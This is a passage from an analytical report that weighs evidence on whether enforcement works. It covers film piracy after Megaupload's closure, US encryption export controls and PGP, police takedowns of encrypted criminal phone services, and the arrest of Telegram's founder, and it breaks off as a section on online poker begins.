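### Box-office takings for 308 films

Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer (2017), in *Piracy and Box Office Movie Revenues*, compared films instead of countries. They used archived movie2k.to pages to identify films available on Megavideo before January 2012. They tracked the weekend box office takings of 308 films in 14 countries during 2011 and 2012, and compared the change for films that had been on Megavideo with the change for those that had not.

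On average, films that had been on Megaupload earned less after it closed, though the estimate was barely distinguishable from zero. The effect varied with the number of screens on which a film had opened. Revenue for the top tenth, the blockbusters, rose by 273% compared with mid-sized releases. Revenue for the bottom tenth fell by 85%. The mid-sized films, 80% of the sample, showed no significant change.

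The percentages are too imprecise to take literally. Closing one website did not nearly quadruple the takings of Hollywood's biggest films, and the 90% confidence band for that estimate runs from a gain of 47% to a gain of 843%. The band for small films runs from a loss of 4% to a loss of 98%. The bands are wide because few films stay in cinemas long enough to be showing both before and after the closure, and only about one in 18 of the weekly figures came from after it.

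Peukert and colleagues prefer the end of each of the two bands nearest zero, a gain of 47% and a loss of 4%. They count the other 80% of films as unchanged and calculate an average gain of 4.3%, which they describe as similar to the result for digital sales. The agreement is weaker than it sounds because it depends on choosing those two ends. Their direct estimate of the average effect was negative.

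The contrast between large and small films is more believable than the size of either effect. The researchers attribute it to word of mouth. Someone who watches a small film free may recommend it to a friend who then buys a ticket, and a distributor with little money for advertising depends on such recommendations. A blockbuster has television advertising and gains little from them. The evidence is indirect because nobody observed the conversations, but two results are consistent with this explanation. Remakes, whose stories audiences already know, did better after the closure than original films or sequels. Films available on The Pirate Bay, a BitTorrent site that stayed open, showed no comparable change, so a general shift in demand for pirated films is an unlikely cause.

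### Why both Megaupload results can be true

The two studies measured different films at different stages of release. A free stream is a close substitute for a digital rental, which is also watched at home, but not for a cinema ticket. Films also reach digital stores only after leaving cinemas, when word of mouth has already had most of its effect. Danaher and Smith's data came from three major studios, whose films tend to open widely, while the box-office sample included independent films. Gains for the major studios online are therefore compatible with losses for small films in cinemas.

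The kino.to study found hardly any move to lawful services, which is consistent with the Megaupload closure having raised digital sales. Danaher and Smith's estimates imply that the closure raised digital sales in Germany by about 7%, but these sales made up less than 4% of German home video. A rise that small would be very hard to detect in the browsing records of 5,000 people, especially because the records covered visits to websites but not purchases made inside Apple's iTunes program. Rivals' behaviour also matters, because kino.to users could switch to movie2k.to the same evening, while several of the obvious replacements for Megaupload had stopped working.

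### Whether lawful services did more than enforcement

Quintais and Poort argue that enforcement mattered little. In 2017 they surveyed nearly 35,000 people in 13 countries about how they had obtained music, films, series, books and games, and compared the answers from six European countries with a 2014 survey. The share of internet users who had used an unlawful source in the past year fell from 69% to 52% in Poland, from 47% to 38% in Sweden and from 71% to 64% in Spain, but rose by one point in Germany. Piracy was most common where incomes were lowest, and in most countries it changed over time roughly as incomes would predict. They concluded that people stop pirating when lawful services become affordable and convenient.

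Their best evidence comes from the Netherlands, where music piracy fell from 35% to 23% of people between 2008 and 2012, while piracy of films and television rose from 11% to 18%. Lawful music streaming, Spotify in particular, became available in those years, and nothing as good existed for films. A change in enforcement could explain this only if it had affected music pirates but not film pirates. In the United States, piracy of NBC's programmes rose by 11.4% when the television network withdrew them from iTunes in December 2007. It did not fall significantly when NBC returned the following September, which suggests that people who have learned to pirate are slow to stop.

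The argument has weak points. Google paid for the research and had an interest in hearing that enforcement is misguided, because copyright owners regularly press it to remove links to pirated material. The surveys show fewer people pirating, but in most of the European countries unlawful consumption per person went up, so a smaller group was consuming more. And a link between income and piracy does not show that enforcement had no effect, because Quintais and Poort compared laws and asked legal experts which measures were in use, but did not measure how much enforcement each country carried out.

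A study of site blocking points the other way. Courts in many countries can order internet providers to block a site, which needs no raid and no jurisdiction over the operator. Blocking a single site, such as The Pirate Bay, had little or no effect on piracy, since users got round the block or switched to other sites. But Danaher and others found that when many sites were blocked at once in the United Kingdom in November 2014, total piracy fell and people used lawful video streaming more. Visits to other unlicensed sites hardly changed, but visits to VPN services, which let users get round a block, went up.

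The effort of finding a substitute may explain the contrast. One search can replace a single site, but when dozens disappear together, several searches may fail and a cheap subscription becomes more attractive. Some of the measured fall in Britain is probably displacement that the researchers could not see, because VPN users may drop out of the British figures.

The British study also weakens Quintais and Poort's presentation of markets and enforcement as alternatives. Blocking moved people in Britain to lawful streaming, which was already cheap and well known there, whereas the kino.to raid moved people to other unlicensed sites because lawful streaming barely existed in their country. Even so, the surveys offer little evidence that British enforcement reduced the number of pirates. By 2015 British courts had ordered more than 500 blocks, yet the share of internet users who pirated fell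 only from 38% to 36% between 2014 and 2017, a smaller drop than in Poland, Sweden, Spain or France.

Quintais and Poort also estimate that piracy reduces lawful views of blockbusters by at most about 4%. That is less than the 6.5% to 8.5% gain in digital sales that Danaher and Smith attribute to Megaupload's closure. The two figures cover different years and channels, and digital sales were so small in 2012 that a few people switching from piracy made a large percentage difference. But the gap is a good reason not to expect as large a gain from closing a similar site today.

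### Piracy in 2025 and 2026

MUSO, a company that measures piracy and sells protection against it, reported 185.6 billion visits to piracy websites in 2025, 14.2% fewer than in 2024 (*2025 Piracy Trends and Insights*, 2026). It reported just over 219 billion visits for 2022 (*Unlicensed Demand Report*, 2023). Its *2024 Piracy trends and insights* reported 216.3 billion for 2024, a fall of 5.7% from the year before, which implies a peak of about 229 billion in 2023.

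| Type of content | Visits in 2024 (billions) | Visits in 2025 (billions) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 96.8 | 83.4 | −13.8% |
| Publishing | 66.4 | 65.8 | −0.9% |
| Film | 24.3 | 16.8 | −30.9% |
| Software | 14.9 | 11.2 | −24.5% |
| Music | 14.0 | 8.4 | −40.3% |

The pattern broadly supports the view that lawful services reduce piracy. Piracy fell most in music, where a single subscription covers nearly everything. It hardly changed in publishing, where nearly three-quarters of it is manga, Japanese comics that fans translate and post before official editions appear abroad. It fell less in television, where viewers need several competing subscriptions, than in film. MUSO attributes part of the drop in film piracy to a shortage of new releases after the 2023 Hollywood strikes, so some of it may reverse.

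MUSO also thinks site-blocking probably helped move the United Kingdom from fourth to ninth place in television piracy. That is plausible, but a country's rank depends on piracy in other countries too, and MUSO has reason to credit enforcement because it sells anti-piracy services. Visits are also a poor measure of music piracy, since one visit to a torrent site can yield thousands of songs.

European figures moved in the same direction. *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union* (Bornas Cayuela, 2026), a presentation for the EU's Intellectual Property Office, reports an average of 9.2 visits a month per internet user, down from 10.2 in 2023. The office buys its website data from MUSO, so this is not independent confirmation. For Europe as a whole, MUSO's *Portugal’s Piracy Rates Remain Significantly Above European Average* gives 36 billion visits in the period to March 2026, or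 about 79 per internet user. MUSO dates that period inconsistently. If it covers 12 months, as the company says in one place, the total is more than a quarter below the average of about 50 billion a year since 2017.

Live sport has been an exception to the decline in piracy. MUSO reports that live sport's share of television piracy grew from 10.3% to 11.6%, but because the total shrank, visits were almost flat at just under 10 billion a year. Bloomberg (2026) cites the data firm Yield Sec, which counted 1.6 billion views on the ten largest pirate sports sites in the first half of 2025, well up on the previous year. Those sites also promote unregulated gambling and cryptocurrency services and expose viewers to malware, so they may do more harm per visit than a site like kino.to did.

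Paid pirate television is the largest gap in all these figures. Its customers subscribe and watch through an app or a box attached to the television, so they rarely visit the websites MUSO counts. The EU office can count only visits to sign-up pages, so it has to estimate the number of subscribers by assuming that 5%, 10% or 15% of those visitors pay.

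## The Zimmermann investigation and US export controls on encryption

In the 1990s, the American government tried to keep strong encryption from foreign users. Encryption programs were a much harder target than a pirate film site, which police can shut down by taking its servers, because a program keeps working on every computer that has a copy.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone who holds the key, in effect a long number, can read it. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, so the strength of a well-designed system depends on the length of its key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A machine testing a billion a second would try them all in 18 minutes, but would need more than two years for a 56-bit key and about 10²² years for a 128-bit key.

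The US government classed encryption as a munition because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, the US Munitions List included products with keys longer than 40 bits. Exporting them without a licence could bring ten years in prison and a million-dollar fine, as the defence lawyer Philip Dubois explained in *Dubois' correspondence*.

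### How PGP left the country

Dubois's client was Phil Zimmermann, an American software engineer who wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email, and gave it away in June 1991. In *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001), Zimmermann recalls sending it to friends to upload. One posted it to Peacenet, a network that political activists used in many countries. Another posted it to a Usenet discussion group with a "US only" tag, which Zimmermann believed would keep it in the country. The tag was only advisory and did little to limit where the post went. By September 1992, volunteers around the world had adapted PGP to other kinds of computer and translated it into about ten languages.

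US Customs began investigating soon afterwards. Federal prosecutors in San Jose dropped the case on 11 January 1996 without charging anyone and, according to IEEE Cipher's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation*, declined to say why. The prosecutor William Keane still tried to preserve some of the threat, telling the Wall Street Journal, "I caution people against concluding the Internet is now free for export" (quoted in McCullagh, 1996). Simson Garfinkel, who had written a book about PGP, thought the government wanted to avoid the embarrassment of a trial and still keep everyone scared, according to the *AP story on PGP* (1996).

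Few people seem to have been scared enough to stop. Zimmermann did become more careful about what he said. He had wanted PGP to reach people who needed protection from their own governments, but he writes in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021) that he could not say so during the investigation because it would have helped prove intent. He also believes the case made PGP more popular. That is plausible, since news of the kino.to raid sent some Germans to other pirate sites, but nobody counted PGP's users before and after, and Zimmermann is not a neutral judge.

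The export rules did affect how PGP spread abroad once a company published it. Zimmermann founded PGP Inc. after the investigation ended, and in 1997 the source code of its new version went on sale in the United States as a printed book of 12 volumes and 6,000 pages, because the export rules did not cover books. Activists took the volumes to Norway, scanned them and corrected the text, and by August the code was on a University of Oslo website. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* quotes their organiser as saying that "Phil Zimmermann and PGP, Inc. have no part in this". The company, which had an address and assets at stake, left the exporting to volunteers who did not. According to IEEE Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported*, a Dutch site had already posted the code without claiming this was legal.

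### Bernstein's lawsuit and the new rules

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, went to the government before publishing his encryption algorithm, Snuffle. In June 1992 he submitted the code and papers explaining it to the State Department, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. The department treated Snuffle as a munition, and Bernstein sued in 1995, arguing that the rules stopped him from publishing his own research. On 6 May 1999 two of three federal appeals judges agreed with him. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), Judge Fletcher treated the rules as a licensing scheme for publication, which the First Amendment almost never allows.

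Bernstein's victory lasted less than five months. On 30 September the appeals court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case (Hug, 1999). Two weeks earlier the government had announced that it would simplify encryption exports. It published the new rules on 14 January 2000, and the larger panel never decided the case.

Zimmermann says the controls collapsed in 2000, which slightly overstates the change. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* says that under the new policy officials still reviewed products before sale, collected reports afterwards and could block sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces. But the main obstacle for companies selling ordinary software was gone. The lawsuit was one of several pressures. Congress had bills before it to loosen the controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's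 *Encryption Export Controls*, and software companies were lobbying hard for them. It is not possible to say with any confidence how much each contributed.

### Two counts of foreign products

The industry's favourite argument was that foreigners could already get strong encryption elsewhere. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey led from George Washington University, found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 used algorithms the survey classed as strong, with keys longer than 56 bits. The researchers judged foreign products about as good as American ones on average.

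The researchers had an interest in the survey's findings. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that opposed the controls, paid part of the survey's cost. Two of the five researchers worked for Network Associates, which had bought PGP Inc. in 1997, according to the online biography *Philip Zimmermann*. But the survey lists the products and their makers in an appendix, so a sceptic could check them.

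Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar's *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016) repeated the 1999 count when American and British officials were again asking for access to encrypted data. It found 865 products from 55 countries. The increase from 805 in 1999 is not evidence of growth, because only the 2016 figure includes American products.

| Survey | Products made outside the US | Countries outside the US | Products made in the US |
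|---|---|---|---|
| December 1997 | 656 | 29 | 963 |
| May 1999 | 805 | 35 | not recounted |
| February 2016 | 546 | 54 | 304 |

On a like-for-like basis, the number of foreign products fell by about a third between 1999 and 2016. Schneier and colleagues think the internet made so many separate national products unnecessary, because anyone could now download the same program. Differences in method may explain as much of the fall. The 1999 total came from a database that its compilers had been adding to since 1993. They spent most of their effort finding new entries, so it probably included some discontinued products. The 2016 list began with suggestions from readers of Schneier's blog. Both teams say their lists are incomplete.

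The rise from 35 countries to 54 is more useful evidence, because it means that by 2016 no government could have cut off the supply by acting against companies at home. Some suppliers were also hard to assign to any one country. When the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a free program for encrypting disks, abandoned it in 2014, other programmers continued it from France, Germany and Tanzania. The same year, the company Silent Circle moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland.

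Neither survey measured how many people used any of these products. If each of the 546 foreign products in 2016 had 20,000 users, an invented figure, together they would have reached about 11 million people, far fewer than use a popular American phone. Schneier and colleagues acknowledge that the most widely used products are American. They conclude that criminals would easily switch if the law weakened those products, but they show only that alternatives exist. Researchers measured a diversion rate for kino.to, but nobody has done so for encryption. By contrast, technical staff at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, predicted in a 2018 essay that criminals would not simply change services once they knew that the authorities had access.

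### Weak browsers for foreign customers

Netscape and Microsoft made the browsers that most people used, and neither could treat the export rules as Zimmermann's volunteers did. They offered a version with 128-bit keys to Americans and one with 40-bit keys to most of the world. A large firm with government customers, listed shares and offices in Washington would have risked a great deal by exporting the stronger version.

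Foreign firms openly filled the gap. Brokat, founded in Germany in 1994, sold banks software that added 128-bit encryption to their customers' browsers, whose own encryption was weak. An advisory committee to the US government, quoted by Hoffman and colleagues, credited Brokat in 1998 with half of the European internet banking market. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British firm, sold a similar product. Business had moved to accountable suppliers with customers such as Deutsche Bank, but these suppliers answered to governments other than the American one.

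In late 1996 the government offered to let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they submitted plans to build in key recovery, a way for someone other than the user to obtain the key. The same advisory committee reported that foreign competitors and some foreign governments then told customers that all American encryption came with a back door.

The weak versions outlasted the rules by 15 years. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on a method of encryption, and many websites still accepted the old export methods. In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK. An attacker on the same network could alter the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The website then replied with a 512-bit key of the kind used to set up the connection, and because of a bug, several major browsers accepted it. Keys of this kind have to be much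 longer than the ones described above to be equally strong. Breaking the 512-bit key took hours and about $100 of rented computing, after which the attacker could read or change the traffic.

A second flaw, Logjam, followed in May 2015. It let attackers use a similar trick against another export-grade method, but the weakness lay in the rules for making the connection rather than in a programming mistake. Both flaws exposed Americans as well as foreigners, since attackers could make an American's up-to-date browser use a method designed for export in the 1990s. The researchers who found FREAK reported no sign that anyone had exploited it, so the harm was a long exposure to risk rather than a known loss.

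### Whether the controls delayed encryption for everyone else

The controls applied only to exports, but they could also weaken the products sold to Americans, because a firm that wanted to sell one product worldwide had to make its encryption weak enough to export. McCullagh also circulated a July 1996 letter to the Washington newspaper The Hill, in which Zimmermann argued that American companies were leaving good encryption out of their software because it would cost them foreign sales. Zimmermann had a company to promote by then, so a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes, is better evidence. It concluded that the controls "may have discouraged" American producers from improving the security of general-purpose software, and neither agency had much reason to exaggerate the harm done by its own policy.

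The same study found that American software still dominated world markets, and that American encryption remained the usual choice where strong encryption was not on offer. So for several years most people abroad were probably using weak American products, even though enthusiasts could download strong encryption from Oslo. If the aim was to keep ordinary foreign communications readable for a while, the controls may have worked well. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, expected them to achieve only a delay. Its 1996 report called widespread use of encryption "inevitable in the long run" and recommended relaxing the controls gradually.

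It is harder to establish how long the delay lasted, because encryption did not become the default when the controls ended. Zimmermann wrote in 2001 that PGP was still almost the only way anyone encrypted email, and most web traffic stayed unencrypted for more than a decade after that. The controls can explain the 40-bit browsers of 1998, but they are a poor explanation for the unencrypted websites of 2010. Site owners had other reasons not to encrypt, since certificates cost money, encryption slowed older servers, and few customers asked for it.

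### Apple's withdrawal of an encryption feature in Britain

In February 2025 Apple similarly stopped offering its Advanced Data Protection feature to new users in Britain. The feature stores the keys to most of a customer's iCloud data only on the customer's own devices, so Apple cannot read the data even under a court order. Two weeks earlier, on 7 February, the Washington Post reported that the Home Secretary had secretly served Apple with a technical capability notice, an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that requires a company to maintain the ability to help investigators.

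The withdrawal was narrow. Apple lists ten kinds of data that lost the option of end-to-end encryption, including backups, photos and notes, while messages, video calls and 15 other kinds are still encrypted that way. Most customers had never turned the feature on, according to a Washington Post report cited in TechRepublic's *Apple Breaks Silence on UK Probe*. Apple says it has never built a back door and never will. But for anyone in Britain who had not already turned the feature on, Apple keeps the keys and can respond to a warrant, so *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) concludes that the company in effect complied.

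American politicians were the main obstacle to the notice. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September, which was believed to cover only British users. Apple's first legal challenge ended because circumstances had changed, and the company brought a second in July 2026. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals have a separate claim.

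On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears national security cases, confirmed that Apple had received a notice, which the government had argued would endanger national security to admit. The notice's contents remain secret. The judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), have not yet considered whether it is lawful, and the parties are aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple cannot remotely switch the feature off for British customers who already had it, and has said they will have to do so themselves to keep their accounts. It had set no deadline by late November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

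Smaller suppliers are under much less pressure. Someone in Britain can encrypt files with VeraCrypt, the French continuation of TrueCrypt, before uploading them to iCloud, so that Apple holds only data it cannot read. VeraCrypt is free and has no British business for the Home Office to threaten. No one has published how many British customers had turned on Apple's feature, or how many have since found a substitute. Most people who would have relied on Apple to protect their photos will probably not go to the trouble. People with something serious to hide have more reason to, and some criminals were already paying for specially encrypted phones.

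## Police action against encrypted phone companies and Telegram

The specially encrypted phones that criminals buy are ordinary handsets with altered software. Resellers charge around €1,000 for the phone, plus a subscription for encrypted messaging with other subscribers. Between 2018 and 2024, police closed at least seven such services, including one they had been running themselves.

The police wanted the evidence in the messages, and they wanted to take a secure service away from criminals. These aims conflict, because closing a service also ends the flow of evidence.

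### Where the customers went

The first company closed was Phantom Secure, a Canadian firm that sold modified BlackBerry phones. The FBI arrested its chief executive in March 2018. About half of the 20,000 devices it had sold were in Australia, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Going dark*. The Australian Federal Police's *Operation Kraken* (2024) describes how criminals then moved from one service to the next.

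| Service | Closed | Users | Where police and reporters say customers went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom Secure | 2018 | about 20,000 | Other encrypted phones |
| EncroChat | June 2020 | about 60,000 | Mostly Sky ECC, some to Anom |
| Sky ECC | March 2021 | about 70,000 | Anom and other services |
| Anom | June 2021 | about 11,000 | Other encrypted phones |
| Matrix | December 2024 | nearly 8,000 | No account published |

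The move from EncroChat to Sky ECC is the best-known case of displacement in this market. EncroChat warned its subscribers in June 2020 that someone had compromised the service, and told them to get rid of their phones. Nine months later, Belgian and Dutch police raided users of Sky ECC, which by then had 70,000 customers and carried three million messages a day. Dutch police said many EncroChat users had switched to Sky ECC, according to Computer Weekly's *Police crack world's largest cryptophone network* (2021).

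The evidence shows only that "many" EncroChat users moved to Sky ECC. Nobody has published the number of Sky ECC customers before EncroChat closed, so we can't calculate a diversion rate like the one for kino.to. Sky ECC certainly already had its own customers. Belgian police had spent two and a half years planning their operation against it, and a quarter of its active phones were in Belgium and the Netherlands, especially around the port of Antwerp, whereas about a sixth of EncroChat's users were British.

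After Phantom Secure closed, the FBI and the Australian Federal Police secretly ran their own encrypted phone service, Anom, to attract displaced users. Undercover agents promoted it at first, and criminal gangs moved to it as police shut EncroChat and Sky ECC, according to The Record's *FBI and Australian police ran an encrypted chat platform*. For three years, some of the people displaced by enforcement paid for a service that gave police their messages.

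Even so, Anom reached only part of the market. iTnews' *Police analyse 19 million messages captured in AN0M encrypted comms sting* (2021) reports that it had 1,650 users in Australia, about a sixth of the number of Phantom Secure phones there three years earlier. The most popular service in Australia in 2021 was Ciphr, which police had not acted against. After Anom was exposed, Ciphr barred its Australian resellers from providing the service. That looks like general deterrence, but it was narrow, since the company gave up one country and police said that Anom's users had "moved to other encrypted devices".

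Police closed Exclu in 2023 and Ghost in September 2024. They closed Matrix that December, after Dutch and French investigators had read its messages for three months. Dutch police said that criminals "now use a larger number of smaller service providers", according to The Record's *Police shutter MATRIX encrypted chat service used by criminals* (2024). Eurojust, which coordinates prosecutors across the EU, also reported that customers were turning to less established or custom-built tools, and attributed the change to the closures (*International operation takes down another encrypted messaging service used by criminals*, 2024).

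The user numbers fit that account. Matrix had about a ninth as many users as Sky ECC and accepted new ones only by invitation. Sky ECC had a website, a named founder and a $5 million prize for anyone who could break into one of its phones. It denied being a tool for criminals and said that it deactivated accounts used for crime. OCCRP's *The Crime Messenger* (2024) reports that the founder and 30 others are defendants in a Paris court case. A new supplier therefore has good reason to stay small and hard to find.

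Prices suggest that the closures did not make such services scarce. EncroChat charged €1,500 for six months, plus the price of the phone. Four and a half years later, Matrix charged €1,300 to €1,600 for six months. Repeated police break-ins may have made customers less willing to pay for these services, which would hide some scarcity, but a real shortage should still have raised prices.

### What the police gained

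The takedowns succeeded as intelligence operations. By mid-2023 Europol had counted 6,558 arrests from EncroChat, about one for every nine users, and about €900 million in seized or frozen assets and 103.5 tonnes of cocaine, according to OCCRP's *Encrochat Encrypted Phone Service Busts Result in 6.5K Arrests, €900M Seized* (2023). In Britain, where EncroChat had around 10,000 users, the National Crime Agency's *Operation Venetic* (2022) reported 2,864 arrests by June 2022. Some of the people arrested had probably never owned one of the phones, but even half that rate would be far above American music downloaders' risk of being sued.

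Becker's model predicts that a risk that high should change behaviour, and it did, but mainly by leading people to switch phones. The police arrested people for dealing in drugs and weapons, using evidence from a service they had already broken into. Anyone who escaped arrest could reduce the risk by buying a different phone and stay in the drug trade. The arrests also reached only a small part of organised crime. Euronews' *Un rapport d’Europol analyse les réseaux criminels les plus menaçants* (2026) gives Europol's latest count of especially threatening criminal networks in the EU as 731. Together they have 400,000 members, more than 60 times the number of EncroChat arrests worldwide.

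When customers moved to other encrypted phone services, the police lost less than they would in most markets. Neither EncroChat nor Sky ECC was giving messages to the courts, so a customer who moved from one to the other became no harder to investigate. But the police could no longer reach so many users through one service. A raid on Sky ECC in 2021 gave access to the conversations of 70,000 people. To reach as many through services the size of Matrix, police would have to repeat a long international investigation about nine times.

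### Whether a fragmented market hampers criminals

Fragmentation also makes these services less useful to criminals, because subscribers to a closed service can't reach people on a rival one. A smuggler with partners on three services would need three subscriptions, at a total cost of roughly €9,000 a year. A cocaine importer could easily afford that, but it might put off a street dealer. Repeated police break-ins also make it harder for customers to trust any seller's promises. Small companies have less money for security, although Europol judged Matrix, a smaller service, technically more complex than either EncroChat or Sky ECC.

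The University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks?* (2025) describes simulations by the university's researchers of how criminal networks respond to police pressure. The simulated networks became harder to monitor just when enforcement was heaviest, and they kept coordinating. Casper van Elteren, one of the researchers, said that networks may become more decentralised and sometimes "temporarily more active". Removing central figures could still work under certain conditions. Because these results come from simulations, they show that crackdowns could have this effect but not how often they did after 2020.

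The better test would be whether drugs became scarcer or violence fell, but no published study appears to isolate the effect of any of these closures on either. The nearest evidence comes from Australia, where a government programme estimates drug use by testing sewage.

| Year to August | Methamphetamine used in Australia (kg) |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 11,516 |
| 2020 | 11,147 |
| 2021 | 8,838 |
| 2022 | 9,018 |
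| 2023 | 10,585 |
| 2024 | 12,815 |
| 2025 | 15,791 |

The Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission's *National Wastewater Drug Monitoring Program Report 25* shows that drug use was close to its lowest point when police made the Anom arrests in June 2021. Use has been rising since that August, and four years later it was 79% higher.

That comparison is unfair to the police, because the pandemic had already disrupted supply. *Declines in methamphetamine supply and demand in Australia during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that the price of a small dose rose from between $17.50 and $50 to between $50 and $250. Use would probably have recovered regardless of what the police did. But the 2025 figure is also 37% higher than the figure for 2019, before the pandemic, so any lasting effect of the Anom arrests must have been small compared with whatever else was driving demand.

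A short-lived effect is more plausible. The Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission's *Law enforcement's impact on the meth market* finds that large seizures reduce methamphetamine use after a delay of one to three months. The Anom operation led to the seizure of about four tonnes of drugs of all kinds in Australia, according to RUSI's *Targeting Enablers of Transnational Crime*. The annual figure for 2022 could easily hide a dip of a few months.

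The only evidence on violence concerns drug enforcement in general. RAND Europe reviewed eight kinds of drug enforcement for the British government and found more studies linking it to a rise in violence than to a fall, according to Filter's *UK Govt. Publishes Report Indicating Drug Policing Boosts Violence*. The eight did not include closing a messaging service. Police also tend to act where violence is already growing, which would produce the same link. However, Dell's study of Mexican towns avoided that problem and still found that crackdowns raised violence.

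Police already hold data that could support better research. If they published the number of EncroChat users in each country or region, economists could repeat Danaher and Smith's Megaupload comparison, using drug prices or shootings instead of film sales.

### The arrest of Telegram's founder

Telegram is much larger than any of these phone companies, and most of its use is lawful. Nearly a billion people use it for private messages and public channels. Criminals use the channels to advertise stolen data, drugs and fraud. French police arrested its founder and chief executive, Pavel Durov, on 24 August 2024. The allegations included complicity in running a platform that enabled illicit transactions by organised crime. Lawfare reports that prosecutors sought the arrest after noticing how many investigations had stalled because Telegram did not respond. Durov was questioned for four days,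 then paid €5 million in bail and had to report to a police station twice a week, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Telegram’s toxic recommendations perpetuate extremism* (2024).

Telegram changed its terms within a month. Fortune (2024) reported that Telegram would give the authorities users' IP addresses and phone numbers in response to valid legal requests. Its earlier policy had allowed this only in terrorism cases.

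Telegram's own figures show that it acted on the new policy. In the first nine months of 2024 it met 14 American requests for user data, covering 108 users. Over the whole year it met 900 requests, covering 2,253 users, according to 404 Media's *Telegram Hands U.S. Authorities Data on Thousands of Users* (2025), so nearly all of the disclosures came in the last three months. Some of those may have answered old requests that Telegram had ignored, but the rise lasted into 2025. Mein-MMO's *Telegram assures you absolute privacy* (2025) reports that Telegram disclosed data on 22,777 users worldwide in the first quarter of that year, about four times as many as a year earlier.

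This is strong evidence of specific deterrence, and it came long before any trial. But Telegram was already cooperating with the authorities in India, its largest market, before the arrest. Durov's figures, reproduced in 404 Media's *Telegram Confirms it Gave U.S. User Data to the Cops* (2024), show that the company met 2,461 requests from India in the first quarter of 2024 and 2,151 in the second. The arrest seems to have extended that cooperation to countries Telegram had felt able to ignore.

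Telegram also removed far more material. It blocked 43.5 million channels and groups in 2025, though that total presumably includes a lot of ordinary spam. The security company Check Point dates serious enforcement to February 2025, six months after the arrest, so other pressures may have contributed.

### Whether criminals left Telegram

Several groups announced that they were leaving Telegram. KELA's *Three Months After the Storm* (2024) followed five of them and found that they mostly kept their channels or opened new ones. The ransomware gang Bl00dy quit on 24 September 2024 and was back a month later. KELA, which sells intelligence on cybercrime, also found that criminals shared an average of about 247,000 links to Telegram a month, compared with about 700 to its rivals Signal and Discord combined.

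The count has a serious flaw because KELA gathered the links from Telegram channels and so missed anyone who had left Telegram altogether. More than a year later, Check Point counted invitation links across underground communities and still found 3 million for Telegram, against 153,000 for Discord and 8,000 for Signal, according to CyberInsider's *Telegram’s tightened moderation failed to dislodge cybercrime*. One Russian-speaking group moved to a smaller service in early 2025 but came back when its followers did not join it.

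Independent research suggests the same. In *From Chat to Crime*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Verhaar (2025) identified 71 Dutch Telegram channels that traded in illegal goods. By February 2025, 38 were still active, while some of the other 33 had closed and some had gone private. Sellers regrouped within Telegram, and Verhaar found no sign of a mass move to other platforms. The timing suggests the new policy scared some administrators, but Verhaar says the data cannot prove it.

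*DarkGram* (2024) measured how many followers moved to replacement channels after Telegram removed criminal ones. Telegram removed 64 of the channels in the study, and 52 of them had posted links to a replacement. A median of 43.8% of followers joined the new channel within a week, and the figure was 51.7% for channels that traded in leaked passwords. The share who kept using criminal channels was probably at least that high, because some followers may have joined other channels later or already belonged to them.

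Kaspersky (2025), another security company, reached a contrary conclusion. It studied more than 800 blocked criminal channels and concluded that blocking was leading fraudsters to explore alternatives. But fraudsters can explore alternatives while staying on Telegram, as KELA's five groups did. Kaspersky's data also end in 2024, before most of the removals. They show channels lasting longer on average even as Telegram blocked more of them.

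The difference from the phone companies probably comes from what each kind of customer needs. A smuggler has to reach only a few partners, who can all agree to buy a new phone, while a seller of stolen card numbers needs to reach strangers, who are on Telegram. EncroChat's customers also had to leave because their service had shut down, whereas Telegram stayed open. The chance of exposure on Telegram also remained small. The 22,777 users exposed in a quarter were about one in 44,000 of its users, although the chance must be much higher for an active criminal.

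This was a better outcome for the police than a mass departure from Telegram would have been. Telegram can now identify some of its users when a court asks, while several of the services that criminals discussed as replacements have little or no data to hand over. Closing Telegram might have pushed the same people towards services like these.

The case has moved slowly. French authorities let Durov return temporarily to Dubai, where Telegram is based, in March 2025. On 8 July 2026 investigating judges questioned him for the fourth time, for more than six hours, according to an AFP report relayed by Petrov (2026) in *Павла Дурова вновь допросили во Франции*. His lawyers said that nearly two years of investigation had produced no evidence to support the charges. The investigation was still open on 31 July, when one of the lawyers told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) that there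 was nothing to say about its progress. Durov has said that Telegram would rather leave the French market than give in to the demands of French officials, whom he accuses of selling data on cryptocurrency investors to criminals.

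## Online poker after 2006 and 2011, and the state orders against Bovada

Players on an online poker site deposit money, win it from one another and expect to withdraw it, while the site keeps a small commission from each pot. An American court may be unable to reach a company on a Caribbean island, but it can reach the banks and card companies that the company's customers use. These businesses are chokepoints, third parties that many suppliers depend on, and American authorities have been putting pressure on them for more than 20 years.

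### A law against payments

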